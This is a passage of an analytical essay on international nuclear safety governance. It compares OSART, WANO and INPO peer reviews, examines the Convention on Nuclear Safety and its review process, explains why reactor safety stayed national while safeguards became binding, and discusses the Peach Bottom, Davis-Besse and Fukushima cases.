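|---|---|---|---|
| Who invites the reviewers | The state, usually for an operator that wants a review | The operator, which accepts regular reviews as a member | The US operator, which accepts regular evaluations as a member |
| Who reviews | IAEA team leaders and foreign experts, mostly from other operators | A team from outside the operator's organisation | INPO staff and people on loan from other operators |
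| Standard used | IAEA safety standards | WANO's standards of excellence | The industry's own standards, which go beyond the law |
| Who reads the result | The operator, regulator and government, then the public unless the state objects | The operator | The operator, while other chief executives hear how the plant did |
| What follows from a bad result | Advice, then a follow-up mission if the state invites one | A follow-up after about two years, and extra help | Closer monitoring, and pressure from other chief executives |

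A state decides on each of the IAEA's OSART missions separately and can wait as long as it likes before requesting another. An operator that joins WANO or INPO instead agrees in advance to a series of reviews, including any it would rather not host when they fall due. The 216 OSART missions up to Borssele average about five a year worldwide, for more than 400 reactors. Novovoronezh's previous mission was in 2015, and that team reviewed a different reactor on the site.

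## The Convention on Nuclear Safety: states reviewing one another

A government can avoid an IAEA mission by not requesting one. If it joins the Convention on Nuclear Safety, however, it must report every three years on the safety of its nuclear power plants and take questions from other governments. Those governments review the report but do not visit the plants.

Representatives of 84 countries adopted the Convention in June 1994, and it took effect in October 1996. It covers only land-based civil power plants, not military reactors. By April 2026 it had 98 parties: 97 states and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community.

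### Firm duties and loose standards

The IAEA published the treaty as INFCIRC/449, and the full text appears in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on Nuclear Safety Text*. Other governments can easily check whether a state meets some of its duties under the treaty, such as filing a report or having a regulator that can suspend a plant's licence. But each state still makes most of the decisions about how safe a reactor has to be.

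| Subject | What a state must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Reports (Article 5) | Report before each review meeting on how it has carried out its duties | How much detail to give |
| Meetings (Articles 20, 21 and 24) | Attend a review meeting at least every three years | Whom to send, beyond one delegate |
| Regulator (Articles 7 and 8) | License and inspect plants, through a regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy | How strict the safety rules are |
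| Existing reactors (Article 6) | Review their safety and urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements | Which improvements are reasonably practicable |
| Radiation (Article 15) | Keep doses as low as reasonably achievable and within legal limits | The legal limits |

Article 6 gives a state wide discretion over when to close an old reactor. If the state cannot upgrade the reactor sufficiently, it should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible, but in choosing the date it may consider its energy needs, the alternatives and the social, environmental and economic effects. A country that depends on one dangerous plant for much of its electricity could use this clause to keep the plant running for years.

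The treaty has no provisions for verification, as the NTI, a US research group, points out. It also has no penalties. Under Article 29, parties that disagree about what the treaty means or how to apply it must consult one another at a meeting. The IAEA provides the secretariat, but its Board has no role in judging whether a state has kept its promises. A state with an unconvincing safety report can mostly expect harder questions, whereas safeguards can lead to a finding of breach.

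### What "incentive" meant

The treaty's preamble calls it an "incentive Convention", though it offers no money or other reward. The experts drafting it agreed on this approach in October 1992, according to Jankowitsch and Flakus's *International convention on nuclear safety*. They wanted the initial requirements to be low enough that states with weak safety systems would join. Regular reporting and questions from other countries would then push those states to improve.

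The drafters were thinking especially of countries with older Soviet-designed reactors. *Nuclear Safety*, a review of the draft treaty by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, noted that some of these reactors lacked basic safety features. The State Department made a similar case for ratification in a letter printed in the U.S. Senate's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995), explaining that countries would apply basic principles rather than detailed standards while they built up their own safety systems.

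This was a reasonable bargain. If the treaty had set strict technical standards, governments with substandard reactors would have had to close them, pay for expensive repairs or stay out of it. Many would probably have stayed out, and other countries would then have had no right to question them. Including inspectors in the treaty would have caused a similar problem, because states had long resisted outside control of reactor safety.

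Foreign regulators can look for gaps in a state's report and compare it with the previous one, but the Convention does not let them check it against conditions at the plant. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, therefore overstated what the review meetings could do when he told the 1994 conference that they would verify that states were meeting their obligations.

In a survey the GAO published in 2010, most of the parties that replied considered the Convention useful. They rated the duties to have a strong, independent regulator and to write a national report among its most useful parts. Since the parties were judging their own treaty, this is only weak evidence that reactors have become safer. But the ratings suggest that much of the benefit comes from what governments do at home before anyone reviews them.

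### A review from start to finish

About 19 months before a review meeting, the parties divide into country groups. According to the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), they rank the countries with nuclear plants by number of plants, place the top-ranked countries in different groups and draw lots for the rest. They then spread the countries without plants across the groups. A state therefore cannot choose friendly reviewers, as it might if groups formed by region or alliance.

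This method puts the United States and China in different groups because both are near the top of the ranking. Each can still send written questions about the other's report and join that part of the discussion, but only members of a country's own group help decide the final text of its review.

National reports are due seven and a half months before the meeting. The regulator normally writes the report with help from the plant operators. The NRC and INPO prepared the latest US report, according to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). A report describes how the country has carried out each of its obligations and what it has done about problems raised at the previous meeting.

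Any party can then send written questions about any other party's report through a website open only to the parties. For the April 2026 meeting, questions were due by 15 December 2025 and answers by 16 March. France's nuclear regulator, ASNR, and its nuclear operators answered more than 240 questions put to France, according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). ASNR also sent questions and comments to more than 80 countries.

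At the meeting, each country gives a short presentation to its group, answers the written questions and takes more from the floor. In 2026, seven groups heard 79 presentations over five days, so each group heard from two or three countries a day.

A rapporteur from outside the group drafts a review of each country beforehand, and the country can comment on the draft. The group then agrees on the final version by consensus. It should record any disagreements, but the country under review is a full member of the group, so it can presumably block a suggestion it dislikes.

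France's group commended France's plan for recruiting and training nuclear workers as a "good practice", meaning something that few other countries had done and that others could copy. It also listed nine areas where France had performed well. The two difficulties it identified for ASNR were reviewing several applications for new reactors at once and taking a position on running existing reactors for more than 60 years. Both are serious, but ASNR would have known about them without the review.

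Across all the countries, the groups identified 164 "challenges", 57 "suggestions", 207 areas of good performance and 22 good practices. A challenge may be a weakness or a difficult task. A suggestion is an action the country needs to take to carry out the Convention better, and the groups made fewer than one, on average, for each country that gave a presentation. By comparison, the IAEA team at Borssele raised 11 issues about a single reactor.

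The meeting ends with a public summary report, which Article 25 requires the parties to adopt by consensus. Under the guidelines, the report should point out significant concerns without naming the countries involved. Article 27 makes the debates confidential and lets states protect commercial and security information under their own laws.

The IAEA puts the national reports online within 90 days of the meeting unless a state objects. After the 2017 meeting, every party's report was public for the first time, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention*. Some countries publish more than their report. Canada has published its answers to other countries' questions and the group's review of its report, as the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* page shows. In most cases, though, the public can read a country's report but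 not other governments' assessments of it.

### The Swiss amendment

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, and more than 160,000 people had to leave their homes. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed adding a paragraph to Article 18 of the Convention, which covers the design and construction of plants. The paragraph would have required states to build plants with the aim of preventing accidents and, if one happened, avoiding releases that contaminate land outside the plant for a long time. Its second sentence, which applied the same aim to existing plants, was the most contentious part.

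At the 2014 review meeting, two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposal. But Russia and the United States opposed it, according to diplomats cited in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015). Swissinfo reported that the two governments took the same side even though their relations were at a post-Cold War low over Ukraine.

Some opponents argued that national parliaments would take too long to ratify an amendment, when the aim was to improve safety quickly. Some diplomats also feared that a tougher treaty would put off countries already reluctant to submit fully to peer review. Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, added in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety* that many countries feared the cost of upgrading old reactors, and that some thought it unclear what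 upgrades the amendment would require.

The objection about ratification was fair. The Convention then had 77 parties. If they could not reach consensus, 52 of them would have had to vote for the amendment, and 58 would then have had to ratify it before it took effect. Even then, it would have bound only the countries that ratified it.

Countries without nuclear plants would have supported the amendment, as would those that already had similar rules, including most EU members. But Wanner said Switzerland did not force a vote because the United States, China and India could have declined to ratify it, leaving a large number of the world's reactors exempt. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine ambassador who chaired the conference, warned against a "two speed" regime.

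On 9 February 2015 the parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus. It includes the Swiss aim for new plants. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and timely improvements where "reasonably practicable or achievable". The parties agreed to cover these principles in their national reports, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015).

The declaration is not legally binding. Wanner still called the result a success and considered the text more specific than the Swiss proposal in some respects, such as the regular assessments. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* was less favorable, because the declaration did not require operators to install back-up systems to contain radioactive material after an accident.

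The declaration gave reviewers a good reason to ask what a country was doing about its old reactors. But the phrase "reasonably practicable" was already in Article 6, and each government still decides what it means. In 2026 the parties reaffirmed the declaration and concluded from their own national reports that their actions remained in line with it.

### Absent states and unanswered questions

The parties cancelled their 2020 meeting because of the pandemic and combined it with the next one, in March 2023. That left six years between reviews, twice the treaty's limit. The combined meeting drew 81 of the 91 parties, a record at the time, according to *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, an article in the *Yearbook of International Environmental Law*.

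The tenth review meeting took place in Vienna from 13 to 24 April 2026, and 87 of the 98 parties attended. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026) lists the countries that fell short at each step.

| Step | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| National report | 13 parties filed none, and 11 filed late |
| Written questions | 33 parties asked none |
| Answers | Of 5,481 questions, 156 received late answers and 79 received none |
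| Attendance | 11 parties stayed away |
| Presentation | 8 parties attended but did not present |

These figures look worse than they are, because none of the countries that stayed away or filed no report has a nuclear power plant, so most had little to tell the others. A few other lapses matter more. China, which has one of the world's largest nuclear programmes, filed its report late. Mexico has a nuclear plant but asked no written questions. Bangladesh, which was building its first plant, was one of three countries that didn't answer the questions they were asked.

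The summary report acknowledges that a "relatively high number" of parties only partly met their obligations in the review. The presidents of the previous two meetings had noted the same problem. The parties responded by encouraging everyone to take part and asking the IAEA for more training.

A more serious dispute concerned Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russian forces have occupied since 2022. Russia reported on it as a Russian plant. The British delegation replied that only Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant, and urged the meeting to reject Russia's reporting, according to the UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026).

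The summary report mentions a party that could not fully meet its safety obligations because it had lost control of a plant in an armed conflict, but it does not name Ukraine. The conflicting statements are in a separate report, cited in a footnote. At the same meeting, Russia gave one of three presentations in a session on strengthening national regulators. The need for consensus kept Russia and Ukraine in the same review, but it also prevented the parties from jointly condemning what Russia had done.

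Iran has never had to face such questions about its Bushehr plant. In 2011, shortly before the plant began producing electricity, an IAEA official said Iran would be the only country operating a nuclear power plant outside the Convention, according to TimesLIVE's *UN nuclear agency urges Iran to join safety forum* (2011). Iran once signalled that it would join. In The National's *Iran tries to calm fears over nuclear power plant*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, said peer review would let Iran's neighbours learn about its safety practices and raise concerns.

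Iran was still not a party to the Convention in April 2026, so the countries across the Gulf had no right under it to ask how safely Iran runs its Bushehr reactor. Iran's safeguards agreement does entitle inspectors to check whether it has diverted fuel from the reactor.

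## Why safeguards became binding and reactor safety stayed national

The IAEA began with the right to inspect some reactors for safety as well as for diversion. Its founding Statute, which 81 countries approved in October 1956, treated the two tasks much alike. If a state received nuclear material or equipment through the agency, the agency could require it to follow health and safety measures, and inspectors would check that it did. In 1957 the commission preparing for the agency's opening thought it would be convenient to combine safety and safeguards inspections, according to *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) by David Fischer, who had helped negotiate the Statute and then worked at the IAEA for more than 20 years.

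The IAEA set out the detailed rules in *The Agency's Health and Safety Measures* (INFCIRC/18, 1960). A state with an assisted project had to follow the agency's safety standards, or others that the agency judged equally effective. It had to report every year on excessive radiation exposures and on waste, and to notify the agency within 48 hours of detecting a major incident. If the project involved large amounts of radioactive material or fairly high doses, the agency could inspect it up to twice a year. It could also inspect after a major incident, or whenever the Board of Governors told it to.

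The agency hardly used these powers. It never formally appointed safety inspectors, though Fischer mentions a few inspections in the early 1960s, apparently by staff from its health and safety division. Monica Washington found that no uninvited safety inspection ever took place. Around 1960 the Board decided to keep safety inspections separate from safeguards inspections, which ended the idea of one visit for both purposes.

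In February 1976 the Board revised the rules and replaced inspections with "missions", which would advise a state with its agreement. The new text still allowed the agency to initiate a mission itself, but by 1997 it had never done so. An early IAEA tally listed 48 safety missions, of which 18 concerned where to build a plant and only eight reviewed installations that were already operating.

The Board had already approved rules for international safety inspectors. Any explanation of why reactor safety stayed national therefore has to account for why governments let the inspectors' powers lapse while strengthening safeguards.

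### From a world authority to a bargain

The first plans for controlling nuclear energy went much further than inspection. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by advisers to the US government, proposed an international authority that would own and manage all "dangerous" nuclear activities, meaning chiefly those useful for making bombs. Countries and companies could run the rest. There would have been little reason to separate safety from safeguards under this scheme, because the authority would have run the dangerous plants itself.

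Bernard Baruch, the US representative, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations that June. The United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear weapons, destroy all existing ones within three months, and only then discuss controls. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that states report on their nuclear programmes and accept inspections. Fischer considers this proposal similar to the system that most countries accepted 20 years later, except that it would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. The Americans and their allies rejected the proposal as inadequate.

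In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan in which the nuclear powers would contribute material to a common pool for peaceful use, and a new agency would look after it. Many people expected the agency to become the world's main nuclear supplier. Its safety rules would then have spread widely, because any state that wanted a reactor or fuel from it would have had to accept them.

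Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind for the IAEA, but when it opened in 1957 none of them was likely to start soon, as Fischer recalled in *Looking back*. The United States and the Soviet Union had found that they could win friends by supplying research reactors directly. By the end of 1959 the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries. Few of these countries needed the IAEA as a supplier, so its safety rules applied to very little.

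Safeguards became binding because the United States, the main nuclear supplier, wanted them. Most American supply agreements included safeguards, which the IAEA was expected to take over eventually. The Soviet Union did not ask for safeguards, but it made its customers promise to use its help peacefully and to return the used fuel. Neither government seems to have shown similar interest in having the IAEA inspect its customers' reactors for safety.

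Safeguards on individual plants and fuel supplies still left a state free to build a bomb with other material. France tested a nuclear weapon in 1960 and China in 1964, and governments worried about who would be next. In response, they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promised them access to the technology. All parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers, also agreed to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

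For many states, the most valuable part of the bargain was probably that their neighbours would make the same promise. A government that gave up the bomb needed to know that its neighbours had too, and inspectors could help check this. According to Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), non-proliferation treaties now bind all but ten states not to acquire nuclear weapons. Five of the ten are the recognised nuclear powers. States have never made a comparable bargain over reactor safety.

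### Chernobyl as a test

Reactor safety stayed national even after Chernobyl, which suggests that governments had not left it to each state only because they underestimated accidents. The plant was then about 400 km from the nearest international border, yet its fallout spread across much of Europe. The rest of the world did not learn of the accident for two days. Governments then set such different limits on radioactivity in food that one country would have rejected strawberries that another considered safe.

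Governments had several chances, before and after the accident, to make international safety rules binding.

| When | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Make the IAEA's new reactor safety codes legally binding | The Board chose recommendations |
| After Three Mile Island (1979) | Adopt treaties on reporting accidents and on emergency help | The Board settled for guidelines |
| After Chernobyl (1986) | Adopt treaties on the same two subjects | States approved both within five months |
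| 1980s, once the codes were complete | Make the codes binding after all | The Board refused again |
| From 1992 | Refer to the codes in the Convention on Nuclear Safety | The drafters left them out |

The two treaties of 1986 were a real change. One requires states to warn others about accidents that could affect them, and the other arranges help in an emergency. Washington notes that 51 countries signed them within hours of their approval. In 1960, INFCIRC/18 had already given states 48 hours to report a major incident, but only for projects the IAEA assisted.

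The conference that approved the treaties also declared that "each country is responsible for ensuring the highest level of safety". States asked for more help, and the number of OSART missions rose from six in 1986 to 11 in 1989. Eight years after the accident, they adopted a convention under which they review one another's safety reports. But they never gave anyone the right to inspect a reactor's safety without an invitation.

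Fischer observed that governments tended to keep the IAEA at a distance while nuclear energy was doing well, and to give it a larger role after something went wrong. After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, states gave inspectors wider access through the Additional Protocol, whereas a reactor accident led to warnings and advice. Shock alone therefore cannot explain the difference.

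### Whose problem is an accident?

The usual explanation is that diversion threatens other countries, whereas governments regarded accidents as a domestic matter. That view of accidents may explain the decisions of 1960, but not those of 1986. Washington reports that it was common until Three Mile Island, but some governments already recognized that accidents could affect other countries. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden signed an agreement with the IAEA on emergency help after nuclear accidents as early as 1963, and Copenhagen residents made many complaints about Sweden's Barsebäck reactor, 20 km away. Chernobyl convinced the remaining governments, but there were still no international safety inspectors.

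A narrower version of this explanation is more convincing. An accident can cross borders and still do most of its damage at home. More than 300,000 people in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia had to leave their homes in the ten years after Chernobyl. UN scientists calculated that people in the worst-affected region of Europe outside the former Soviet Union would receive an average dose of 1.2 millisieverts over 70 years, compared with about 170 millisieverts from natural sources. By contrast, a government that builds a bomb expects its enemies to bear most of the harm.

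A second, closely related explanation is that operators and their governments already want to avoid accidents. According to the lawyer Paul Szasz, whom Washington quotes, the IAEA came to treat governments' interest in safe operation as a "sufficient surety", at least for the small reactors it assisted.

This guarantee gave little protection at Chernobyl. Earlier accidents, at Leningrad in 1975 and at another Chernobyl reactor in 1982, had already revealed major weaknesses in the design. Tests at a similar plant in Lithuania in 1983 exposed the control rod fault that probably contributed to the explosion three years later. Fischer says the Soviet authorities knew about the design's defects and did little or nothing to correct them. They did not want an explosion, but they wanted electricity and had run these reactors for years without a disaster on this scale. A foreign inspector with the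 right to publish findings might have made the defects harder to ignore.

Still, a shared interest in avoiding accidents helps explain why governments chose advice over enforcement for reactor safety. In August 1986, four months after the Chernobyl explosion, Soviet experts came to Vienna and spoke freely about most of the defects in the reactor and in the way its staff had run it. They could do so because everyone there wanted to prevent another accident, whereas a government that has diverted plutonium has no reason to explain how it did so.

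### No agreed line, and a high price for crossing it

Safeguards inspectors can apply the same standard in every country because 8 kg of plutonium is the same amount everywhere. Common rules for reactor safety are harder to write because reactors differ in age and design, and an operator can sometimes make up for a design weakness by changing its procedures. National pride and commercial interests added to the difficulty. When the IAEA began work on its safety codes in 1974, some people suspected a plot to hold back the French and German nuclear industries by imposing American standards on them, a suspicion Fischer calls unfounded. The drafters of the Convention on Nuclear Safety later left the codes out because they did not want to freeze standards that would need to change.

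These are good reasons to avoid detailed uniform rules but weaker reasons to avoid inspectors. INFCIRC/18 had already avoided the problem by accepting any national standards that were equally effective. By 1987, replies from 47 countries showed that the basic purposes and functions of their nuclear regulators generally matched the IAEA's recommendations. After Chernobyl, international teams also studied the various Soviet designs and largely agreed on what was wrong with each.

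The safety review teams could not draw a clear line between compliance and breach. Two competent engineers can disagree about whether the same old reactor is safe enough, and a government that does not want to close it will cite the engineer who thinks it is.

A related explanation is that poorer countries feared rules they could not afford, since a containment building or a remote site can multiply the cost of a plant. Countries with strict rules feared that any standard everyone could agree on would be weak and would undermine their own regulators. This second fear seems exaggerated, because an international minimum does not stop a country from setting stricter rules, though it may give a lazy government an excuse to do no more than the minimum.

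The first fear was as strong after Chernobyl as before it. Armenia closed its Medzamor plant in 1989 because of safety concerns after a severe earthquake, then ran so short of energy that it reopened one of the two reactors. In the mid-1990s Lithuania got 83 per cent of its electricity from nuclear reactors of the Chernobyl type. A safeguards inspector would ask either country for access to its records and facilities, but a safety inspector might have to ask it to shut down reactors it needed for electricity.

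Safeguards are therefore much easier to comply with than strict safety rules for a state that does not want to build a bomb. The state has to accept inspections, paperwork and some risk to its commercial secrets, but it can keep running the same plant in the same way. With an old reactor, even an honest state may be unable to afford the changes a strict safety inspector would require.

### Blame and sovereignty

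The IAEA had its own reasons to be cautious. If it inspected a reactor that later had an accident, people might hold the agency partly responsible. INFCIRC/18 stated that the agency would have "no liability whatsoever", but this could not protect its reputation. The agency was also supposed to promote nuclear power, and strict safety rules make nuclear power more expensive.

This may well explain some of the agency's timidity in the 1960s, but little of what it did after Chernobyl. In early May 1986 the director general, Hans Blix, went to Moscow at the Soviet government's invitation and inspected the wrecked plant from the air. The agency then greatly expanded its safety work. The agency runs a similar risk with safeguards, because a state may build a bomb after inspectors have found nothing wrong, yet it kept inspecting after the scare over Iraq.

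The remaining explanation is sovereignty. Governments do resist foreign control of their power plants, and some of the interests they defend in the name of sovereignty are commercial. For years the IAEA could not set up a worldwide system for reporting incidents at nuclear plants, apparently because states considered the information confidential. A list of incidents might also have made a particular manufacturer look bad. The agency opened such a system to all its members in 1983, and Britain, Canada and Yugoslavia joined in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident.

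Sovereignty alone cannot explain why safeguards became binding while reactor safety stayed national, since safeguards intrude on sovereignty too. Baker lists respect for national sovereignty among the pressures on negotiators of nuclear verification, along with cost, disruption and the protection of secrets. States raised these objections but accepted inspectors because they got something they wanted in return.

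After Chernobyl, governments could have offered one another a similar exchange, each admitting safety inspectors on condition that the others did. Countries with large nuclear industries had little enthusiasm for such arrangements. After Three Mile Island, France, West Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom had stressed the responsibility of national authorities. Nearly three decades after Chernobyl, the United States and Russia were both still against binding rules, as their opposition to the Swiss amendment showed.

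One reason, which probably deserves more weight than it usually gets, is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the nuclear powers demand inspections of other countries while remaining largely exempt themselves. A reactor safety treaty could not have worked the same way, because the two best-known accidents had happened in the United States and the Soviet Union, and exempting both would have been absurd. The most influential governments would have had to open their own reactors to inspectors and accept the findings.

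### Who gains from the risk

Reactor safety stayed national even though Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, which suggests that whether a hazard crosses borders matters less than whether the host state gains from what other countries fear. A state that diverts plutonium can use it to build a bomb, so others cannot leave it to police itself. A reactor explosion harms the host too, so other countries can plausibly hope that the host will listen to safety advice, especially if it can afford to follow it. And if no one can say exactly when a reactor becomes too dangerous to run, it is difficult to write a treaty that does more than advise.

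This distinction is imperfect, because a government may gain from running a risk even if it would lose from an accident. When Armenia restarted the Medzamor nuclear plant, its people got the electricity, while people in neighbouring countries shared the danger without the benefit. The Soviet authorities had made a similar choice by running reactors they knew to be defective. In such cases, the government may already know what foreign experts would tell it, and its own interest in safety does not reliably protect its neighbours.

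## How well nuclear peer review has worked

Governments relied on advice for reactor safety partly because they expected operators to follow it. The IAEA analysed 35 OSART follow-up visits from 2012 to 2018 and found that the plants, which had invited the reviewers, had resolved or made satisfactory progress on more than 95 per cent of the findings.

This is decent evidence that plants act on the report, but weaker evidence that they become safer. The 95 per cent includes problems that plants are still working on as well as those they have solved, so Borssele would have scored 100 per cent despite its three unfinished issues. The IAEA was also judging the effect of its own service, and only at plants that had invited its reviewers back. Most importantly, the figure covers only the problems that reviewers noticed, so a plant could score 100 per cent even if the team had missed its most dangerous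 fault.

### Better-run reactors in the United States

The American record covers a longer period and a whole industry. A year after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the country's reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time. By 2010 the industry's capacity factor, the share of its maximum possible output that it produced, had been above 90 per cent for three years, according to Claims Journal. That is roughly 50 per cent more electricity from the same capacity. Utility officials gave INPO some of the credit.

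Unplanned shutdowns seem to have become rarer too. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, describes research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1998 that modelled INPO's effect on American plants. It credited INPO's work with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. In 2020 INPO set a ten-year target of halving "consequential events", which it regards as precursors of more serious ones. INPO executive Jeff Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten the annual target every year.

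It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every American nuclear operator belongs to it, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with and must assume how the plants would have performed without INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners permanently closed some struggling plants in the 1990s, which raised the average without improving the rest. Jack Devanney, a pro-nuclear writer who admires INPO's inspectors, thinks much of the rise in output in the 1980s came from demand catching up with an overbuilt electricity system. He credits INPO with much of the remainder, including shorter refuelling stops.

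Capacity factor is also an imperfect measure of safety. A well-maintained reactor breaks down less often, but a company can keep output high by postponing a needed inspection.

INPO has still probably made some difference, because its evaluators know the work and operators have strong reasons to listen to them.

### Why operators listened to INPO

Joseph Rees gave the best-known explanation in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of the American industry after Three Mile Island. Each company's future depended on how well the others ran their reactors, because the public and politicians would blame the whole industry for another accident. Even a company with excellent plants therefore had a selfish reason to care about badly run plants elsewhere. Michael Morris of American Electric Power made the same point in 2010 when he said "we sink or swim together".

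The companies were also tied together financially. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, the owners of other reactors may have to help pay the claims after a serious accident at one plant. According to Camacho, insurers also refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Devanney says it would be nearly impossible to insure an American plant outside INPO.

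INPO's advice could also save money. Place puts the cost of recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million. And a chief executive who ignored the advice still had to face the heads of the other companies.

Rees also stressed the role of the regulator, the NRC. INPO could embarrass a chief executive, but only the NRC could close the plant, so an operator that ignored INPO risked having to deal with the NRC instead.

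### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1989

All these pressures existed at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors, but for more than two years they were not enough. INPO had been warning the owner, Philadelphia Electric, since an evaluation in December 1984. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift.

In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to the company's board. The company's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC with an account of what the company had done.

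| INPO evaluation | Result | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | "Clear evidence of declining performance" | Drew up an improvement programme in 1985 |
| December 1985, earlier than normal | The lowest rating, 5 | Reacted defensively at the meeting on the results |
| October 1986, earlier than normal | A slight improvement, to 4 | Reorganised its nuclear management |
| September 1987, during the shutdown | Back to 5, with many of the same problems | Announced another reorganisation |

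Pate had also written to the chief executive and met him privately. Senior NRC officials had done the same. They asked the company's leaders to come to Washington in June 1986 and met the chief executive again that November. The insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, had arranged in 1984 to receive every INPO evaluation of the company's reactors as a condition of insurance. In his chronology, Pate mentions no action by the insurer before the shutdown.

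INPO's evaluators had correctly identified low standards, weak supervision and a management that resisted criticism, but they had not discovered how badly the shifts were behaving. Six General Electric engineers, whom the company hired in late 1986 to make the operators more professional, told the company's managers what was happening and, when that failed, told the NRC. The NRC (1988) confirmed that the sleeping was pervasive and that shift supervisors and operations managers knew about it.

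Even after the shutdown, INPO struggled to get information. In December 1987 it asked to see the company's internal investigation, and the company refused. Pate insisted that INPO had an inherent right to know the facts, and the company finally let an INPO manager read the interviews, a stack of paper about seven inches thick, at company headquarters. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

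Pate then bypassed the executives and told the board that the company's leadership had created the problem and that moving the same managers into new positions would not solve it. He also asked the company to send the letter to the insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC.

Austin resigned about three weeks later, and the chief executive retired in April. *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by the local campaign group TMI-Alert, links both departures to INPO's criticism. The timing supports this, but the shutdown was also costing the company an extra $5 million a month for replacement electricity. The NRC imposed a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in its history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). The newspaper's *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that the NRC did not let the plant restart until April 1989.

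In this case INPO's reviewers saw the underlying fault, but the company ignored their private warnings while the reactors were running. INPO's criticism carried much more weight once the NRC had closed the plant and the board had to decide whom to believe. This supports Rees's view that INPO needed a strong regulator behind it. It also shows that peer reviewers who understand a company's management well may still not know what its staff do at night.

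### Davis-Besse, 2002

In March 2002, a football-sized cavity was found in the steel lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio, according to the NRC. Cooling water had leaked through cracks in the lid's nozzles, and its boric acid had corroded the steel. The hole was about six inches deep, Nuclear Engineering International reported, and only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the high-pressure water. There was no accident, but GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* describes the damage as the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

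In 1993 the industry and the NRC had already considered whether leaking nozzles could cause extensive corrosion of this kind. They thought it unlikely because somebody would notice the leak first, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. At Davis-Besse, signs of corrosion were present from at least 1998, but the owner, FirstEnergy, missed several chances to recognise them.

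A task force set up to learn from the incident concluded that it was preventable. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the task force blamed the NRC, the owner and the wider industry for failing to follow up on relevant experience. The finding is uncomfortable for INPO, because one of its main jobs is to spread lessons between plants.

INPO later concluded that the root cause was putting production ahead of safety, in a confidential report to operators that was leaked to the *New York Times* in November 2002, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002). INPO also warned that other companies might have the same problem.

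The fault was within the scope of INPO's reviews, which cover maintenance and how managers deal with known problems. INPO's evaluators must therefore have either missed the warning signs or failed to get the company to act on them. Outsiders cannot easily find out which, because INPO's reports on its earlier visits are confidential.

Like the peer reviewers, the NRC overlooked the corrosion, even though it had inspectors and legal powers. It also let Davis-Besse postpone the shutdown for the inspection that eventually revealed the damage. A right to inspect is of limited use if inspectors do not recognise the evidence in front of them, or if they accept the operator's reasons for waiting.

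### Fukushima, 2011

In June 2007, less than four years before the Fukushima accident, the IAEA reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA. Ten experts from nine countries and two IAEA staff carried out the six-day mission. Japan asked that the review cover nuclear power plant safety but not radiation protection. IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes this type of review as "neither an inspection nor an audit".

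The first of the team's three main findings was that Japan had a comprehensive legal and governmental framework for nuclear safety. Yet NISA was part of the agency that planned Japan's energy supply, as the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* explains. The Convention on Nuclear Safety already required states to separate regulation from promotion.

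The team's five priority recommendations included clarifying how NISA and Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission divided their work and planning better for future staffing. Moving NISA out of the energy agency was not among them. After the accident, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament found that NISA had in effect let the plant's operator, TEPCO, regulate itself. The commission called this "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International.

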